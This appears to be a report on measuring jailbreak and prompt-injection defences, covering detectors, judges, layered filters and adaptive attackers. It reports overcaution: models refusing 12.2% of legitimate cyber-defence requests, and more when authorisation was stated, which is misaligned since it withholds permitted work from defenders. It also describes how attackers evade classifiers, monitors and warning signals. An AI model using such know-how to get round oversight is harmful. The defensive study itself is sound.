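Multiplying the model's attack success rate by the detector's miss rate gives the complete system's attack success rate only if the detector catches successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often. Suppose 50 of 100 attacks fool the model and the detector misses 10 of the 100. The formula gives 5%, but if all ten missed attacks are among the 50 that work, the true rate is 10%. Testers can avoid the assumption by running every attack through the complete system and counting the harmful answers.

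Answer quality also needs care. Let L0 be the average loss on benign prompts that the gate leaves alone, and L1 the average loss on those it wrongly flags. With a false alarm rate of f, the average loss for benign users is

(1 − f) × L0 + f × L1.

The earlier estimate, f × D, assumed that L0 was zero. If f is 1%, L1 is 40 points and L0 is half a point, the average loss is about 0.9 points, and more than half of it falls on people the gate never flagged. Testers should measure L1 on prompts that trigger the gate, since these may be harder than average. They should also report what the user receives after a flag, because that choice alone greatly changed Fable 5's benchmark scores.

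Averages are even less informative for delay. If 5% of users wait four extra seconds and the rest wait none, the average delay is 0.2 seconds, which no user experiences.

The judge that grades the answers can also make mistakes. Luo and Han compared four automated judges with human labels, and the best matched the human labels for 82% of answers from undefended models and 90% from defended ones. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only 3 gave usable help. Published attack success rates may therefore overstate real harm, and two defences are comparable only if the same judge graded both.

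### False alarms among experts

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes vague or evasive answers.

The refusals mainly affected the work that matters most during an attack. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against intruders and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

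Stating a legitimate purpose did not help. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that did not. The two groups may have asked for different things, but when the team rewrote the refused requests without the mention of authorisation, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. Models may have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers often pose as security researchers.

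The highest rate in the study was 50%, for requests with both alarming words and a mention of authorisation. That rate is much less certain because the group contained only about ten exchanges, judging from the other percentages.

Of the three models, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Current models may refuse far fewer, or a separate classifier may now block requests that the model would have answered. The team also identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can miscount them. The study is therefore a poor guide to today's refusal rates, but it is good evidence that experts' everyday requests look much more suspicious than other people's.

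A low false alarm rate on easy prompts is little evidence of how a detector will treat security professionals. A test set of recipes, emails and homework questions contains almost nothing that resembles malware analysis, so a detector could raise no false alarms on it and still block a third of a security team's work. XSTest deliberately uses alarming vocabulary, but it consists of short questions rather than professional tasks.

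### How many benign prompts a test needs

The earlier limit of 3/n, for a detector that raises no false alarms on n benign prompts, comes from a short calculation. If the true false alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing none among n independent prompts is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

Claiming a false-alarm rate of at most 0.05% therefore requires testing 3/0.0005 = 6,000 prompts with no false alarms. If one false alarm occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 9,500 prompts.

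These prompts also have to come from the right people. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a security professional, and the defence wrongly blocks 12% of those. A random sample of 6,000 requests would include about six from this group, and the defence would have a 46% chance of blocking none of them. To show that the false alarm rate for security professionals is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 requests from that group with no false alarms. Requests from the same person about the same project provide less evidence, because a detector that accepts one will probably accept the others.

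### When the traffic differs from the test

Setting a threshold on more prompts does not help if those prompts differ from what users send. Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK raised more false alarms on real prompts than on curated ones, and this was typical. In 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model, thresholds meant to flag 5% of benign prompts flagged more than 5% of those in WildChat. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts carried over better to another.

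When the team set thresholds on real traffic with a false alarm target of 1%, none of the detectors that read a model's internal activity caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over 12 kinds. A small change in the threshold could also change the detection rate sharply. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of one kind of attack at a false alarm rate of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%. The team therefore recommends reporting the actual false alarm rate on realistic traffic, along with the detection rate for each kind of attack.

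Attack samples cause a similar problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained activation probes on 18 collections of prompts, many of which were entirely benign or entirely malicious. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.996. When Fomin held out each collection in turn and tested the probe on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912, probably because each collection has its own style. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's collection with 96.6% accuracy, so a detector can score well by recognising the source without learning what makes a prompt an attack.

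In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) found that a change in the data can also distort the baseline. They studied safety routers, which predict how likely each model is to respond harmfully to a request and send the request to the safest one. Researchers usually compare a router with the best single model, but some choose that model by looking at the test results, which a developer can't do before deployment.

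The test used 393 harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public benchmark. When the requests came from categories absent from the training data, a router choosing among five models had an average harm rate of about 13.9%. This was slightly better than the 16.2% rate of the model that looked safest on the training data, which a developer without the router would probably have chosen. The best single model had a rate of 6.5%, less than half the router's, but a developer could have identified it only in hindsight.

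When the requests were divided at random, choosing the comparison model in hindsight made it look only 0.3 to 3 percentage points better, depending on the number of models. When whole categories were held out, choosing in hindsight made it look 4.5 to 11.3 points better. The router's predictions also got worse, with its AUROC falling from 0.856 to 0.651.

Even the fair comparison gives little support for routing. The router's median advantage was zero, and nearly all of its average gain came from picking a better single model for every request. The hindsight effect also varied in size, and it met Bhatti and Vaddina's preset statistical test on only three of seven safety datasets. Whatever the size of the effect, they are right to recommend choosing the comparison model on training data, holding out whole categories, and publishing results for each request so that others can redo the comparison.

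### A good signal without less harm

Bhatti and Vaddina also examined agent tasks in which attackers had hidden malicious instructions in material that the agent loaded while working. This is prompt injection, not a jailbreak, but the gate works the same way. Harm occurred in 0.4% of the episodes in which the agent remarked on the suspicious content, and in 63% of those in which it did not. A defence that relied on such remarks would seem almost perfect, but the link may be exaggerated because one automated judge labelled both the remarks and the harm.

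An attacker who knew which model was running could weaken the signal by choosing among attacks that were already public. This cut the share of episodes in which GPT-5.4 raised a warning from 22.6% to 3%.

Bhatti and Vaddina then used the recorded episodes to simulate a complete system in which a fallback model took over if the first model raised no warning. Warnings were so rare that the fallback handled 94% to 98% of tasks, and its weaknesses therefore determined almost all of the harm. The effect of attacking the signal depended on which fallbacks were available, so it could not have been predicted by measuring the signal alone. When the fallbacks included one unusually resistant model, the attack reduced overall harm by 5 to 11 percentage points because more tasks reached that model. Without it, the same attack increased harm by 2 to 9 points.

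In the same study, a count of zero successful attacks was misleading. Four further defences recorded no successful attacks in 130 episodes, but only ten of those episodes allowed a matched comparison with an undefended agent. With ten episodes, the upper bound on the success rate is 31%, compared with about 3% for 130.

### Which combinations of defences help

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han tested 15 defences alone and in combination. They measured the success of five kinds of jailbreak on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, answer quality on three other models, and delay on Llama-3.1-8B.

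| Defences | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 18.1% | −6.7% | −0.51 s |
| Two input filters | 82.3% | −7.0% | +0.23 s |
| Two output filters | 83.7% | −7.4% | +0.13 s |
| Two output filters and reminder | 83.7% | −9.2% | −0.35 s |
| Two input and two output filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | +0.48 s |
| Two input and two output filters, and reminder | 96.7% | −10.2% | −0.03 s |
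| Two input and three output filters, and reminder | 97.4% | −9.2% | +2.16 s |

*Selected results from Luo and Han.*

Filtering both the prompt and the answer gave the best trade-off between protection, quality and speed. Compared with input filters alone, adding output filters cut the remaining attack success by more than two thirds, while lowering quality by 0.8 points and adding a quarter of a second of delay. Input filters alone left 17.7% of the original attack success, and output filters alone left 16.3%. The two stages shared some weaknesses, because together they left 5.4%, compared with the roughly 3% expected if their failures had been unrelated.

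The value of the safety reminder depends on the other layers. Adding it to output filters alone stopped no more attacks on average and lowered quality. When it was added to both sets of filters, the success rate of the kind of attack that was hardest to stop fell from 20% to 9% on Vicuna and from 16% to 6% on GPT-3.5.

Other layers brought little benefit for the quality loss or delay they added. Adding the guard model YuFeng-XGuard to the two output filters increased the reduction in attack success only from 83.7% to 84.6% and lowered quality by a further 0.6 points. The third output filter in the last row of the table, which reasons before it decides, accounts for most of the two-second delay. It also appears to improve answer quality by a point, but a filter that can only block answers cannot improve them, so differences of about one point in the quality column are probably noise.

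Luo and Han repeated the test on two newer models. On GPT-5.4-mini, a light pair of input filters reduced attack success by 90.4% on average, almost as much as the 92.3% from two input and two output filters. But this average gives equal weight to each kind of attack, including some that rarely worked even without filters. One kind still succeeded on 21.5% of harmful goals against the light pair, while no kind succeeded on more than 1% against the larger combination.

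The two measures of harm to benign users also conflicted. The light pair refused fewer safe XSTest prompts than the larger combination (1.2% against 8%) but lowered quality more on ordinary instructions (6.3% against 1.9%). Input filters do not change the answers to prompts they let through, so the light pair had probably blocked some ordinary instructions. A developer who looked only at XSTest would have chosen the light pair, despite the larger drop in quality on ordinary instructions.

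### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on undefended models, so their test may leave out attacks designed to beat a particular defence. They also allowed only single-message attacks. Most published tests have similar limits, and *AlcaTRAz* discloses them more openly than most papers do.

AlcaTRAz inserts punctuation into the user's prompt according to a rule learned through automated search. The paper tests it only against fixed attacks and treats this as a central limitation. It notes that adaptive attackers have beaten similar defences, and that they could easily tune the kind of attack AlcaTRAz weakened least. The benign test used only short Quora questions. The same judge model guided the search and graded the results, so the rule may partly exploit that judge's quirks. The team also did not check whether random punctuation would work as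 well. Because more than a quarter of attacks still scored 8 or above, the paper recommends AlcaTRAz only as one layer among several.

Fixed attacks are still useful for finding weak defences. The *AI Security Leaderboard* combines 67 published and in-house building blocks into a very large number of attacks, but it excludes any method that adjusts to the model under test. A model that passes may therefore be safe only from attackers who do not adapt.

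A single success rate can understate the danger even when the attacks are fixed. Suppose one version of an attack reaches goals 1 to 60 out of 100 and another reaches goals 41 to 90. The better version has a success rate of 60%, but an attacker who tries both reaches 90 goals. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found this pattern in two families of attack and recommends reporting the share of goals that at least one version reaches.

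*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that defences that look strong against fixed attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted to them. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), fixed attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time against the open model GPT-OSS-20B, while an attacker trained against the model succeeded 94% of the time. Retraining the model with the paper's defence reduced these rates to 4.5% and 1%, respectively. Some defences can therefore survive an adaptive test, at least against the one attacker in that study. Testing with fixed attacks alone would have shown only a modest benefit.

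### Making attacks slow and costly

A defence that a determined attacker can eventually beat may still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose one attempt in 200 succeeds, the system flags 90% of attempts, and the provider closes an account after five flags. An account then lasts between five and six attempts on average, so the attacker needs about 36 accounts for one success. An attacker who learns from failures would need fewer, but identity checks make each new account harder to get.

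Layers, monitoring and repair each make attacks harder. Extra layers lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, monitoring limits how long an attacker can keep trying, and fast repair limits how long a successful method keeps working. Anthropic, for example, took less than three weeks to train a classifier against the technique Amazon reported.

Monitoring is the least certain of the three. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested whether changes in a classifier's scores could reveal a wave of attacks. A classifier gave attacks tuned to fool it the same scores as safe text. The attacks raised a second classifier's scores, but the monitor detected the change in only 14 of 40 trials. Monitoring a classifier that attackers have not targeted can therefore help, but it will miss many attacks.

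Delay also protects better against some harms than others. A cyberattack may need a model's help over many steps, so closing the account or fixing the flaw partway through can stop it. Instructions for a biological weapon may need to leak only once, and a later fix cannot undo the leak. For that kind of request, the time and skill an attacker needs for a first successful jailbreak matter more than how quickly the developer responds.
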